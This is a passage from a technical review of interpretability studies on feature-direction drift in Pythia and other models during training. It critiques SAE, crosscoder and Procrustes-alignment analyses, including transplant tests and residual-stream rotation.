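But this curve is steepest just before the end, whereas Xu and colleagues' curves flatten out. The choice of reference point can't explain that flattening, so it is evidence that movement slows down. The height of the plateau also matters, because a feature's curve can level off while the feature is still far from its final direction. A better measure of speed would be the cosine between a feature's directions at neighbouring, equally spaced checkpoints, because it doesn't compare every checkpoint with the final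 one.

Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, applied the same measure to whole-word embeddings in six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Using whole words avoids the matching problem, because "books" is the same word at every checkpoint, and it avoids the noise from training SAEs. The curve had the same shape, flat at first, then rising sharply to a plateau. In Pythia the rise began well after 1 billion training tokens (about step 500), and the plateau came after 100 billion (about step 48,000). OLMo 3 reached its plateau at about 2 trillion tokens.

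Those are very different amounts of text, but each is about a third of its model's training run, which for OLMo 3 covers 5.9 trillion tokens. The timing therefore seems to depend on the length of the run. If words needed a fixed amount of text to settle, OLMo 3 should have reached its plateau much sooner. This may be because the learning rate falls on a schedule fitted to the run's length. Using the end of each run as the reference point may also contribute.

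Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested grammar at the same checkpoints, for instance by checking whether a model gives "books." a higher probability than "book." after "I love". In Pythia, this preference levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, long before the embeddings did. They conclude that models learn the forms of words before their meanings. But an embedding's similarity to its final version measures its direction, and a model could use a word correctly while that direction is still changing. Their result may therefore be another case of function settling before direction. It can't show that single features drift, because a word's vector is a sum of many features and would also move if the network only added new ones.

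### Firing patterns that are near final by step 1,000

Stecher and colleagues avoid both hand labels and inherited weights. They trained separate SAEs at four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, and matched features across checkpoints by firing correlation. They call a feature a persistent carrier if its chain of matches holds in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

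At step 1,000, the firing patterns of long-lived features already correlated highly with their final firing patterns. The cosine similarity between their decoder columns and the final columns was still near random, and it rose over the rest of training. Pythia-160M's loss was above 5 nats at step 1,000, against about 2.9 at the end, so these features had nearly their final firing patterns while the model was still predicting poorly.

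Another measure, the change from each checkpoint to the next, doesn't depend on the final checkpoint. By step 1,000, the change in firing patterns was within 5 percent of its value for the last interval, from step 120,000 to 143,000. But the change in direction kept shrinking until the end.

The way Stecher and colleagues chose features guarantees part of this contrast. A feature counts as long-lived only if its firing correlation is at least 0.5 at each match, but its direction can change by any amount. They could test for this effect by choosing features only from checkpoints after step 10,000 and then measuring how similar their firing patterns were at step 1,000.

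The chosen features are also a small minority. Of the 3,198 features active in Pythia-160M at step 1,000, only 37 (1.2 percent) became long-lived. Features that fired more broadly were much more likely to survive, with 43 percent of the broadest quarter lasting until the end, compared with 0.6 percent of the narrowest quarter. Broad features are also easier to match. The finding that function settles early therefore applies to a few broad features, and most of the others at step 1,000 had no lasting firing pattern.

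Fourteen of the 51 long-lived features in the smaller model, and 20 of the 49 in the larger, had not yet appeared at step 1,000, so they can't have had a matched firing pattern or decoder column at that point. Stecher and colleagues still report the comparison for all 51 and all 49, and they don't explain what they used for the missing features.

The other problem is that the feature counts don't match. If 43 percent of the broadest quarter of 3,198 features survive to the end, about 340 should remain, but only 37 count as present at all six checkpoints. Further selection may explain the gap. An appendix caption lists two criteria missing from the main definition, "root-level" and "monotonically sharpening decoder". Root-level features are those whose firing patterns contain the patterns of many others. If features were also required to have decoders that steadily approach their final directions,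 the late movement of directions would also be partly a result of the selection.

Stecher and colleagues also used firing statistics at step 1,000 to train a simple classifier to predict which features would become long-lived. Given one feature that would and one that wouldn't, it ranked them correctly about four times in five. They present this as evidence that function comes before direction, but it mainly shows that broad features tend to last. They didn't try the same prediction from decoder directions, so the result doesn't compare function with direction.

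### Putting the old directions back

The most direct evidence that the change in direction matters comes from a transplant test. Stecher and colleagues replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions from the final SAEs and recorded the model's loss as a baseline. They then swapped each long-lived feature's final decoder column for its column from step 1,000 and measured how much the loss rose. They left the encoders unchanged, so the SAE still detected each feature as usual but wrote it along the old direction. For comparison, they also tried removing the features altogether and restoring only the old encoder rows.

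| Change to the SAEs | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M (nats) | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Restore step-1,000 decoder columns | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Remove the long-lived features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Restore step-1,000 encoder rows | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Remove a similar number of shorter-lived features | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Loss here is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. When it rises by 0.96 nats, the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.6, on geometric average. In both models, writing the features along their old directions did about as much damage as leaving them out.

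It is tempting to conclude that the old directions have nothing in common with the new ones, but a short calculation shows that this doesn't follow. Let a feature have strength $f$ and final direction $d$, and let its old direction $d'$ have cosine $c$ with $d$. The squared errors are

$$\lVert f d\rVert^2 = f^2 \ \text{ if it is removed}, \qquad \lVert f d' - f d\rVert^2 = f^2(2-2c) \ \text{ if the old column replaces it}.$$

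The two errors are equal when $c$ is 0.5, so an old direction 60 degrees from the new one gives the same squared error as removing the feature, even though the two directions are far more similar than chance would produce. A perpendicular direction gives twice that error. The break-even cosine is higher if removal means replacing a feature's strength with its average rather than with zero, and Stecher and colleagues describe it both ways. Loss isn't proportional to squared error, so the cosine can't be worked out from the table. The test also can't distinguish a direction that has turned by 60 degrees from one that has turned much further.

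Stecher and colleagues also say that changes in direction after step 1,000 account for most of these features' importance. But the increases in loss can't be shares of a total, because in Pythia-410M the increases from using the old decoder columns and the old encoder rows add up to 1.05 nats, twice the increase from removing the features. The table shows that the final network needs columns and rows that fit it, and that those from step 1,000 don't fit.

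The old columns might not fit even if no feature had moved relative to the others, because a shared rotation of the whole space after step 1,000 would make every one of them fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. SAEs broke down when applied to a model trained from a different seed, but a single rotation brought explained variance back to between 0.85 and 0.99 at internal points of Pythia-70M. The transplant test lacks a control that applies the best-fitting rotation to the old columns before inserting them. It also lacks a control for SAE seed noise, which would insert columns from another SAE trained on the final checkpoint with a different seed. Those columns would presumably fit less well too.

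The increase in loss from removing the 51 long-lived features in Pythia-160M clearly depends on 19 of them, to which an automated labelling procedure gave low-confidence labels. Many of these 19 respond to Unicode replacement characters, which stand in for bytes that don't decode to a valid character, or to fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Removing the 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and sentence openings, raised it by 0.001. The intervals are wide, from 0.06 to 2.55 for the 19 and from −0.31 to 0.17 for the 32.

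This limits what the transplant can show about meaning. Like the token-level features of Xu and colleagues, a feature for replacement characters has a firing pattern that follows largely from the tokens themselves, so it's no surprise that the pattern is already there at step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues found that about a third of the long-lived features were weakly active even at step 0. Transplanting the 32 legible features separately would make their test more informative about learned concepts, but removing those features barely hurts the model, so there may be little to measure.

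The result from Pythia-410M is more reliable. The 95 percent interval for the effect of removing its features runs from 0.48 to 0.56 nats, compared with 0.51 to 1.26 for Pythia-160M. The SAE at the last layer of Pythia-160M also failed. By the end of training, only 37 of its features were active, and they fired on every token. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing them with their average. If the baseline included that layer, as the description suggests, the effects of removing features from Pythia-160M were measured on a model that was already badly damaged.

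The cause of the failure seems to lie in the network, and training the SAE on ten times as much data barely helped. Stecher and colleagues also examined that layer's activations without an SAE. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the largest activation fell from 108 to 15. The effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the activations use, fell from 84 to 28, and by the end it was 13. The model's validation loss kept falling smoothly, so one layer's geometry can change drastically in the second half of training with no sign of it in the loss. The last layer they examined in Pythia-410M showed nothing similar, so this may be peculiar to the smaller model.

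### The turn around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues give the most detailed account of when directions change. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including all 20 before step 10,000, and compared each feature's decoder columns between every pair of checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, directions from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to directions from after it. They call this shift a universal directional turning point. Features turned more slowly afterward, and their final directions still had "notable cosine similarities" to their directions just after the shift.

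The figures behind this statement are for features called emergent, most of which only begin to form around step 1,000. Other features exist from the random starting point and fade later. Before an emergent feature forms, its decoder column is close to zero, but never exactly zero because of the way these crosscoders decide when a feature is active. The direction of a column this small means little. If it is perpendicular to the later direction, that may show only that the feature hadn't formed yet, so most of the sudden turn is probably due to features forming rather than drifting.

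The slower rotation afterwards is better evidence for drift. Most emergent features last for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and stays until the end is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66 percent, so most of these features must last for nearly all of the remaining training. Their directions keep changing during that time, even though the crosscoder gives each feature a single firing pattern across checkpoints. This shared pattern could conceal small refinements in meaning. The crosscoder also starts training with identical decoder columns for all checkpoints. If this has a lasting effect, it should make directions look more alike than they are, so the true rotation may be larger.

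Ge and colleagues show the average similarities in a heat map and don't give a number in the text for how far the directions move. Their analysis of when features emerge gave similar results on two other seeds of Pythia-160M and on a Stanford GPT-2 model, but they report directions only for the original Pythia-160M.

These results seem to contradict Stecher and colleagues, who found near-random similarity between step-1,000 directions and final ones in the same model. The choice of checkpoint may explain the disagreement. *Learning to Read Out* traces changes in the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's output into a score for each possible next token. In three Pythia models, this matrix reorganizes most between about step 512 and step 1,600. Stecher and colleagues' step-1,000 checkpoint falls in the middle of that window, and their next is at step 10,000, so their transplant may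 have used directions that were only partway through a rapid rotation.

If so, columns from step 2,000 might work much better, and most of the movement that Stecher and colleagues attribute to the remaining 99 percent of training could have happened in the next 1 percent. Repeating the transplant with their step-10,000 columns would be an easy way to find out. Almost no loss of performance would mean that later drift hardly affects the model, while a loss close to that from removal would mean that directions keep moving through most of training. The noise in separately trained SAEs also lowers their cosine similarities but not those of a crosscoder, so the two groups might get different numbers even from identical checkpoints.

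At least one direction at step 1,000 is already related to its final version. In one example, *Learning to Read Out* takes the last hidden state of Pythia-1B at that step for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". This state favours "is" when decoded with the unembedding matrix from step 1,000, but favours the correct "are" when decoded with the matrix from the end of training. The early state must therefore already lean towards the direction that the finished network uses to tell "are" from "is". This is a single prompt at the last layer, but it suggests that the near-random average for the long-lived features doesn't hold for everything the network represents.

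### Features that move between layers

The studies of language models compare a layer with itself at different times, but a feature can also move to another layer. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) looked for such movement in a small image-classifying transformer with 12 layers and a width of 192. They trained it for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images. They trained SAEs across layers and epochs, using only the vector used to classify the image.

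For each feature they scored how well every other layer and epoch reproduces its firing pattern. The score is the higher of two rank correlations. One applies the feature's original SAE to the other layer's activations, and the other looks for the best match in the SAE trained on that layer. From the scores they calculated the feature's average layer at epoch $t$,

$$m_t = \sum_{\ell} \ell\, P_{\ell,t},$$

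where $P_{\ell,t}$ is the weight of layer $\ell$, larger where the score is higher, and the weights sum to 1. A feature with equal weight on layers 3 and 5 has an average layer of 4. If this average shifts by more than one layer between the beginning and the end of the feature's active life, and the feature isn't spread too widely across layers, it counts as migrating.

Features migrated mostly to earlier layers and mostly early in training, with average shifts of up to about 2.5 layers. At most 4 percent of the features from any layer and epoch migrated to deeper layers. Deeper layers stabilized first and more firmly. Some features from early layers and epochs lasted for a long time without staying in one place, so in this network too, a firing pattern can persist while its location changes.

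The results don't show whether directions drift within a layer, although the data could. If the original SAE stops detecting a feature but a new SAE at the same layer finds the same firing pattern, the feature's direction has probably changed. Järve and colleagues warn that a low score from the original SAE may mean that a feature has rotated or split rather than disappeared. They use the higher of the two scores, which makes their measure robust to such changes but unable to show how common they are.

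The size of the migration is also uncertain. Each SAE has 960 features, so the best match will often have a moderate correlation by chance. The cutoff for a meaningful score is half of the feature's own best score elsewhere, so even a feature with no true counterpart will pass it somewhere. Järve and colleagues trained the network, an image classifier, with only one seed, and the migration may differ in a language model.

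If features in language models migrate between layers in the same way, evidence from single layers would be harder to interpret. A feature that moved from layer 6 to layer 4 would seem to fade at layer 6 and emerge at layer 4, even though its firing pattern never changed. Ge and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, with no links between layers, so this kind of movement would look like one feature decaying and another emerging in their results.

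## Rotation of the whole space and movement of single features

The measurements of movement described so far don't distinguish a feature that rotates by itself from one that rotates with the whole space. The difference matters for reusing a dictionary, because one matrix can undo a rotation that all features share, but each feature that has moved individually has to be found again.

### Why the residual stream can rotate

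Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves its output unchanged, provided that every matrix touching the stream rotates too. They used this freedom to compress models, by turning the stream so that its least important dimensions could be cut off. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $Q^{\top}Q = I$. Such a matrix preserves all lengths and angles. (It may include a reflection, which makes no difference here.)

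Every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding, changes from $W_{\text{out}}$ to $QW_{\text{out}}$, so each vector $x$ in the stream becomes $Qx$. Every matrix that reads from the stream changes from $W_{\text{in}}$ to $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$ and therefore computes

$$(W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top})(Qx) = W_{\text{in}}x,$$

exactly as before. The nonlinear steps inside each layer receive the same numbers and return the same results, which the layer then writes along the rotated directions. The unembedding matrix is the last reader, and it cancels the last $Q$. All layers add to one stream, so, as *ARO* (2026) points out, the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation.

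A normalization step sits between the stream and each reader. The simplest kind, RMSNorm, only rescales the vector to a standard length. Since $Qx$ is as long as $x$, normalizing and rotating give the same result in either order. But most normalization layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and stretching along fixed axes doesn't commute with a rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore fold the gains into the reading matrix that follows. LayerNorm, which Pythia uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Ashkboos and colleagues fold it into the preceding writing matrices. Folding in the gains and the subtraction reduces the normalization to plain RMSNorm without changing the output.

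Normalization also restricts the possible transformations of the space to rotations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) observes that without it, any invertible matrix could replace $Q$, and the angles between features would be arbitrary.

The theorem shows that a rotated copy of a network would work equally well, but not that training produces one. Training does depend on the axes. In an experiment from *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a rotation that had no effect on the loss changed the matrix Adam learned by about a third of its size. Whether the stream rotates during training, and how far, has to be measured.

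### A turn of 30 degrees

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, with feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (0, 1). A token on which A has strength 2 and B has strength 1 gives the activation vector (2, 1). A later layer reads A with the weights (1, 0) and gets 2. Now rotate everything by 30 degrees:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & -0.50 \\ 0.50 & 0.87 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.23 \\ 1.87 \end{pmatrix}.$$

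The later layer's weights have also rotated, to (0.87, 0.50), so it still reads 2. A probe that kept the weights (1, 0) reads 1.23. On a token where only B is active, with strength 1, that probe reads −0.50 instead of 0.

After the whole space rotates by 30 degrees, features A and B each have a cosine of 0.87 with their old directions, but they are still perpendicular and the network computes what it did before. If B had turned by 50 degrees while the rest of the space turned by 30, the angle between A and B would have grown from 90 to 110 degrees. Rotating the space back would then leave B 20 degrees from where it started, and this difference is its individual drift.

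### Procrustes alignment

In a real network nobody knows $Q$, so researchers estimate it from activations. Let $x_1(t)$ and $x_2(t)$ be the activation vectors for token $t$ at two checkpoints, after subtracting each checkpoint's mean. Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O = I}\; \sum_t \lVert O\,x_1(t) - x_2(t)\rVert^2 .$$

This has an exact solution. Multiplying out the square gives the lengths of the vectors, which $O$ can't change, and the term $-2\sum_t x_2(t)\cdot O\,x_1(t)$, so the best $O$ is the one that makes the sum of dot products largest. To find it, collect the data in one matrix and take its singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers and another orthogonal matrix:

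$$C = \sum_t x_2(t)\,x_1(t)^{\top} = U S V^{\top}.$$

The sum of dot products then equals the trace of $S\,U^{\top}OV$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when $U^{\top}OV$ is the identity, which gives $R = UV^{\top}$.

For a feature with decoder columns $d_1$ and $d_2$ at the two checkpoints, three cosines describe the movement:

$$\underbrace{\cos(d_1, d_2)}_{\text{total}}, \qquad \underbrace{\cos(d_1, R\,d_1)}_{\text{shared rotation}}, \qquad \underbrace{\cos(R\,d_1, d_2)}_{\text{individual drift}}.$$

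In two dimensions, the angles of the shared rotation and the individual drift add. In hundreds of dimensions, the individual drift usually points in a direction unrelated to the shared rotation, and the cosine of the total turn is roughly the product of their cosines. For example, if a feature has turned by 60 degrees in total (a cosine of 0.5) and the shared rotation accounts for 44 degrees (0.72), the individual drift is about 46 degrees (0.69). The individual term also includes noise from the SAE's random seed, which no rotation removes, so that is the term to compare with the noise floor.

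The fitted rotation is a compromise between features, so a stationary feature can appear to drift. Suppose feature A stays where it is and feature B turns by 20 degrees. If the two are independent and contribute equal variance, the best-fitting rotation is 10 degrees, and the features seem to have drifted by 10 degrees each, in opposite directions. If B contributes nine times as much variance as A, the best fit is 18 degrees. The measured individual drift is then 18 degrees for A and only 2 for B.

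Checking the features' relative positions avoids this problem because it requires no fit. A rotation leaves the cosine between every pair of features unchanged, so a researcher can compute these cosines at each checkpoint and compare them. Any change beyond noise means that some features have moved relative to others, although it doesn't show which ones.

### Two checkpoints of Pythia-70M

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann looked for a shared rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one training run, using a version of Pythia-70M that EleutherAI had retrained with a different seed. An SAE trained on layer 3 activations from one checkpoint reconstructed that checkpoint's activations with an explained variance (EV) of 0.907. On the other checkpoint's activations, its EV was −0.86, much worse than predicting the mean. Procrustes alignment raised its EV on those activations to 0.73.

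McCann ran a similar test on a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match. The change between steps 30,000 and 58,000 was much smaller. Without alignment, EV was between 0.90 and 0.95 at all seven points in the network, and alignment raised it to between 0.98 and 0.999.

To measure the size of each rotation, McCann calculated its Frobenius distance from the identity matrix, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. For Pythia it was 16.81. This is hard to interpret by itself, but it converts into an average cosine. For an orthogonal matrix in $d$ dimensions,

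$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\mathrm{tr}(R)}{d} = 1 - \frac{\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2}{2d}.$$

The trace is the sum of the cosines between each axis and its rotated version, so dividing by $d$ gives their mean. With 512 dimensions, the mean is $1 - 282.6/1024 \approx 0.72$, which corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees.

| Comparison | Dimensions | Distance from identity | Mean cosine | Corresponding angle |
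|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, steps 30,000 to 58,000, input embedding | 64 | 10.4 | 0.16 | 81° |
| Toy model, same steps, late layers | 64 | 2.9–3.0 | 0.93 | about 21° |
| Pythia-70M, steps 3,000 to 143,000, layer 3 | 512 | 16.81 | 0.72 | 44° |
| Pythia-70M, different seeds, average over layers | 512 | 31.99 | 0.00 | 90° |

A random rotation in 512 dimensions is at a distance of about 32 from the identity. McCann compares 16.81 with this value and concludes that movement during training covers about 50 percent of the volume of rotations that separates different seeds, but half the distance does not correspond to half the volume. Nearly all random rotations lie very close to 32, because their mean cosine is 0 with a standard deviation of only 1/512. A distance of 16.81 corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.72, about 370 standard deviations from 0, so rotations this close to the identity make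 up a vanishingly small share of the total. Similarly, fewer than one in $10^{80}$ directions in this space lie within 44 degrees of a given direction. The two checkpoints are therefore strongly related, although the old dictionary fails on the new activations.

In a post about the paper, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls the checkpoint comparison "the most dubious part of the experiment" because it covers only one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints. Its interpretation is also uncertain, because something other than a rotation could produce these numbers.

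### Directions that the data leave undetermined

Procrustes alignment is unreliable for directions along which the activations hardly vary. Rotating such a direction hardly affects the squared error, so the algorithm can map it to almost any direction.

This can be badly misleading, as with the toy model's input embedding, which may not have moved at all. According to the table, its directions turned by about 81 degrees, further than anywhere else in the network, and McCann takes this as a sign that drift is concentrated at the input. Yet an SAE from the earlier or later checkpoint still worked there without alignment, with an EV of at least 0.90, which would hardly be possible if the activations had turned that far. The embedding has 64 dimensions, but the task uses nine meaningful tokens and the position code takes up six dimensions, so the activations vary in at most 15. If those 15 didn't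 turn at all and the other 49 turned at random, the distance from the identity would be $\sqrt{2 \times 49} \approx 9.9$. With ten dimensions in use, it would be 10.4, the value McCann measured.

The 44 degrees for Pythia could have a similar explanation. A mean cosine of 0.72 could mean that every direction turned by about 44 degrees, but it could also mean that 371 of the 512 dimensions stayed still while the other 141 turned at random. A better measure would weight each direction by how much the activations use it:

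$$\frac{\sum_t x_1(t)\cdot R\,x_1(t)}{\sum_t \lVert x_1(t)\rVert^2}.$$

At the toy model's input, this would be close to 1 if the embedding really hadn't moved.

The same problem affects McCann's comparison of nine Pythia-70M seeds. The rotations fitted between seeds had the distances and eigenvalue distribution expected of random rotations. McCann concludes that separately trained models differ by a uniformly random rotation. But the match was just as close immediately before the first layer, where McCann reports that the activations occupy very few dimensions. Most of the rotation there is therefore undetermined.

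These tests could also miss a partial match between the models' coordinate axes. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked for one by pairing each axis of one model with its best-correlated axis in another. They used some sentences to choose the pairs and others to score them. They compared Pythia-160M with eleven other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small but appeared in all 12 model pairs, so separately trained models aren't related by a perfectly random rotation.

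### Changes in mean and scale

An EV of −0.86 looks like strong evidence that the space has turned, but an SAE can fail this badly without any rotation. Its decoder adds a learned offset, which usually sits near the mean of the activations it was trained on. Suppose that the mean moves between checkpoints and, in the worst case, none of the SAE's features fire on the new activations. The SAE then outputs only its old offset. If the offset equals the old mean, the squared error is the variance of the new activations plus the squared distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ that the mean has moved, so

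$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance} + \lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\text{variance}} = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\text{variance}}.$$

A shift of 0.93 times the typical distance between an activation and its mean would give exactly −0.86.

A large shift is possible because residual streams can have a large mean. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The average pairwise cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the overall mean.

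McCann's alignment uses centred activations, so it removes any shift in the mean along with the rotation. Part of the improvement from −0.86 to 0.73 may therefore come from re-centring. Applying the SAE to activations that have been re-centred but not rotated would separate the two effects, but McCann doesn't report that test.

A change in scale can make features seem to have moved separately when they only rotated together. If activations grow during training, an orthogonal map can't shrink them again, because it preserves lengths. The SAE would still do worse after alignment even if every feature had followed the shared rotation exactly.

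### The gap that remains after alignment

An EV of 0.73 means that the reconstruction misses 27 percent of the variance, nearly three times the figure of about 9 percent when the SAE is applied to its own checkpoint. Drift in individual features, a change in scale, or features that exist at only one of the checkpoints could each account for the difference.

Aligned models from different seeds did better, with EVs between 0.85 and 0.99. By this measure, two finished models trained from different random weights are closer to being rotated copies of each other than two checkpoints from one training run are. That makes sense if a rotation relates networks that have learned the same thing. Pythia-70M had seen only 2 percent of its training data at step 3,000, and it must have learned a good deal afterwards that rotating its early activations could not reproduce.

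Even a high EV after alignment doesn't show that individual features match. Random noise with the same mean and covariance as the toy model's activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, though it contains no features. EV depends heavily on the few directions with the most variance, which Procrustes alignment fits best. As a stricter test, McCann applied one seed's SAE to another seed's activations and compared when each feature fired. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before alignment and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. At nearly every layer, most features fell below the 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues require for a match. The rotation restores part of the correspondence between features, but much less than the reconstruction scores suggest. McCann doesn't report firing correlations for the two checkpoints, which would measure individual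 drift better than EV does.

### How can decoder columns match in rotated spaces?

McCann's comparison of seeds also found a puzzling similarity between SAE decoders. At the intermediate layers of Pythia-70M, at least 99 percent of the decoder columns in one seed's SAE matched a column in another seed's SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

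That can't be right if the decoder columns follow the models' features, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions makes each feature nearly perpendicular to its old direction. Each SAE had 4,096 features, and the best match among 4,096 unrelated columns has a cosine of about 0.16.

The match is also suspiciously close compared with results from a single network. When EleutherAI trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M from different starting weights, the two shared only 53 percent of their features. Even the features whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72. EleutherAI's threshold is stricter than McCann's, but it would be strange if dictionaries for different networks agreed better than dictionaries for the same one.

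The simplest explanation is that McCann's SAEs all started from the same random weights and their decoder columns never moved far. The paper doesn't state the SAEs' starting seeds, so this is only a suspicion. The small training set makes it more plausible. McCann extracted 65,536 activation vectors per model, or 16 for each feature, while the smallest sample in Ghosh and colleagues' Gemma experiment was 5 million. A barely trained decoder can still reconstruct activations well, because 4,096 directions are far more than are needed to span a 512-dimensional space, and the encoder can learn which combinations to use.

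Brzozowski and Chung show that the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs came from a shared starting dictionary. The decoder columns of these SAEs must be weighted averages of a fixed set of points taken from the data, and earlier work had presented the SAEs as unusually stable from one training run to the next. On Pythia-160M, two archetypal SAEs with the same starting dictionary still had practically identical dictionaries after training. When the starting dictionaries differed, the average best cosine after 50 million tokens was only about 0.65, compared with about 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

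It would be easy to check whether the same thing happened in McCann's experiment. If the SAEs shared their starting weights, column 17 in one dictionary should usually match column 17 in another, and both should still resemble the column they started from. A shared start would mean that the matching columns are no evidence that the two models learned the same features, but it wouldn't explain the failure to reconstruct another seed's activations or the recovery after alignment.

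### Reading early activations with the final output matrix

Another way to test for a shared rotation is to combine parts of a network from different points in training. In *Learning to Read Out*, Matteo He and colleagues decoded the last hidden states of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 with unembedding matrices from other checkpoints. This test doesn't use an SAE, so SAE noise can't affect the result.

If the stream had rotated far after step 1,000, the final matrix should fail on the early states, and rotating the matrix back should fix this. He and colleagues tested this on 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", where the model must score "are" above "is" and guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

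| Unembedding matrix applied to the step-1,000 states | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own, from step 1,000 | 0.800 |
| Final matrix, unchanged | 0.925 |
| Final matrix, rescaled to match the early one | 0.925 |
| Final matrix, with the length of each row matched | 0.922 |
| Final matrix, after Procrustes alignment to the early one | 0.566 |

The result is the opposite of that prediction. The final matrix works better than the model's own without alignment, and aligning it ruins its performance. The early hidden states and the final matrix must therefore already share roughly the same coordinate frame for the distinction between singular and plural. A moderate rotation is still possible, because a direction that has turned by 44 degrees still captures 72 percent of a feature's strength, which may be enough to choose the right verb.

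Alignment probably does so much damage because few directions carry this distinction. He et al. used a dictionary to split the final matrix into features and found eight that matter most for agreement. Removing these eight from the reconstructed matrix lowered accuracy from 0.900 to 0.487, and keeping only these eight gave 0.938. But the Procrustes fit matches the rows for the whole vocabulary, so these eight directions have little influence on it. Likewise, feature A in the example above stood still while the fitted rotation followed the feature with more variance.

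He and colleagues also removed the final directions of those eight features from the step-1,000 hidden states. This took away at most 1 percent of the states' length, yet the accuracy of the model's own early matrix fell from 0.781 to 0.500 on the held-out half of the prompts. So the early network was already using information along directions that the finished network uses for the same purpose. This is good evidence that at least some directions stay roughly in place for more than 99 percent of training.

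The result from He et al. doesn't contradict McCann's. McCann fitted a rotation to activations, whereas He et al. fitted theirs to the rows of the unembedding matrix and studied the last layer of a larger model. McCann also expects the rotation to be smaller in layers closer to the output.

Next-token prediction gave a different result. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, decoding Pythia-1B's step-256 states with the unembedding matrix from step 1,000 instead of their own lowered the loss by 1.50 nats. For step-512 states, the reduction was 0.15 nats. Most of the reduction came from languages in non-Latin scripts. For English, even the best matrix lowered the loss by only about 0.05 nats on the step-256 states and 0.06 nats on the step-512 states. He and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller sample, mostly English and Russian, after aligning the matrices, and a later matrix still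 decoded these early states best. In a 31-million-parameter model whose unembedding matrix learned at a quarter of the usual rate, the step-512 matrix lowered the loss on step-256 states by 0.91 nats. After various alignments, including Procrustes, the reduction was 0.91 to 1.07 nats.

An orthogonal alignment can't change the lengths of the rows or the angles between them. Any gain that remains after alignment must come from a better arrangement of the tokens relative to each other. So even early in training, when the matrix changes quickly, a shared rotation doesn't account for all of the change.

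## Why directions keep moving when the loss barely changes

Early in training, directions move because the network is still learning quickly. The later movement is harder to explain. The loss falls slowly for most of a run, and many features already fire on the same inputs as they will at the end, yet their directions keep turning. Possible causes are noise in the training updates, a pull towards particular solutions among many with equal loss, crowding by newly learned features, and changes in the layers that read the features. The optimizer and the learning-rate schedule complicate all of these explanations.

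### Representational drift in the brain

The noise explanation comes from neuroscience. In several brain regions, neurons gradually change what they respond to over days or weeks, even when the animal's surroundings and behaviour stay the same. This is called representational drift. In the piriform cortex, which processes smells, the response to an odour becomes less and less like the original response, although the animal still identifies the odour. Responses to familiar odours drift more slowly.

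*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025), a review covering brains and artificial networks, defines drift as a change in a task's representation that doesn't revert and leaves performance the same. The movement of feature directions during language-model training fits this definition only roughly. Pythia-160M's loss, for example, kept falling after step 1,000, so some of the later movement must be ordinary learning.

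### Equal-loss solutions in a two-layer network

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out how noise alone can produce drift. Their network computes a hidden layer $h = Ux$ and an output $\hat{y} = Wh$, with no nonlinear step, and learns to reproduce its input. For any rotation $Q$,

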